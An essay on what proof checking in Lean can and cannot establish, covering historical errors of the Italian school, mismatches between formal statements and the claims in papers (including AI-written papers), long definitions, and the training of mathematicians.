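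The proof assistant Lean would have changed the Italian school's history. Enriques would have had to define an infinitely near curve to enter his proof of the completeness theorem, and within days he would have found that he had no working definition. Severi could not have published a checked proof that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, because the statement is false. A pupil who doubted either man could have checked the proof in Lean without sharing the teacher's intuition.

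Somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of 3 or more is false in Lean, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

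Lean would reject any proof of that version. A mismatch is harder to notice when the formal statement is true but weaker than the paper's claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of these omits the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In one of them, the code proves a corollary instead.

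Definitions can also be very long. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passed its check, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

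That kind of evidence works because mathematicians already knew what the theorem should say. A new school often has no such theorem. If an alignment theorist defines "agent" or "trust" and proves something in Lean, the proof shows what follows from the definition, but there is no older result to show whether the definition captures the intended concept. Mathematicians had a different reason to value Noether's condition on chains of ideals, because they found that it applied to one system after another. A definition in alignment theory could be tested in the same way, by whether researchers keep getting useful answers from it about AI systems its author had not considered.

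Lean also cannot judge which theorems are worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that it will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Łukasiewicz's shortest axioms would pass the check as easily as Tarski's work on truth, and Grothendieck's pupils could not have learned from Lean to look at modular forms. As proofs become easier to produce, choosing problems and definitions will probably become a larger part of what a teacher offers, and outsiders will find those choices harder to test than a proof.

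If AI makes proofs easy to produce, students may also lose some of their training. Suslin found Lebesgue's mistake because Luzin had told him to read a paper critically, and Illusie learned algebraic geometry by writing up talks he at first barely understood. An AI can now check a paper or write up a talk, probably with fewer errors. Teachers who hand over these jobs will need another way to teach beginners to recognize a gap in an argument and choose a definition that closes it.
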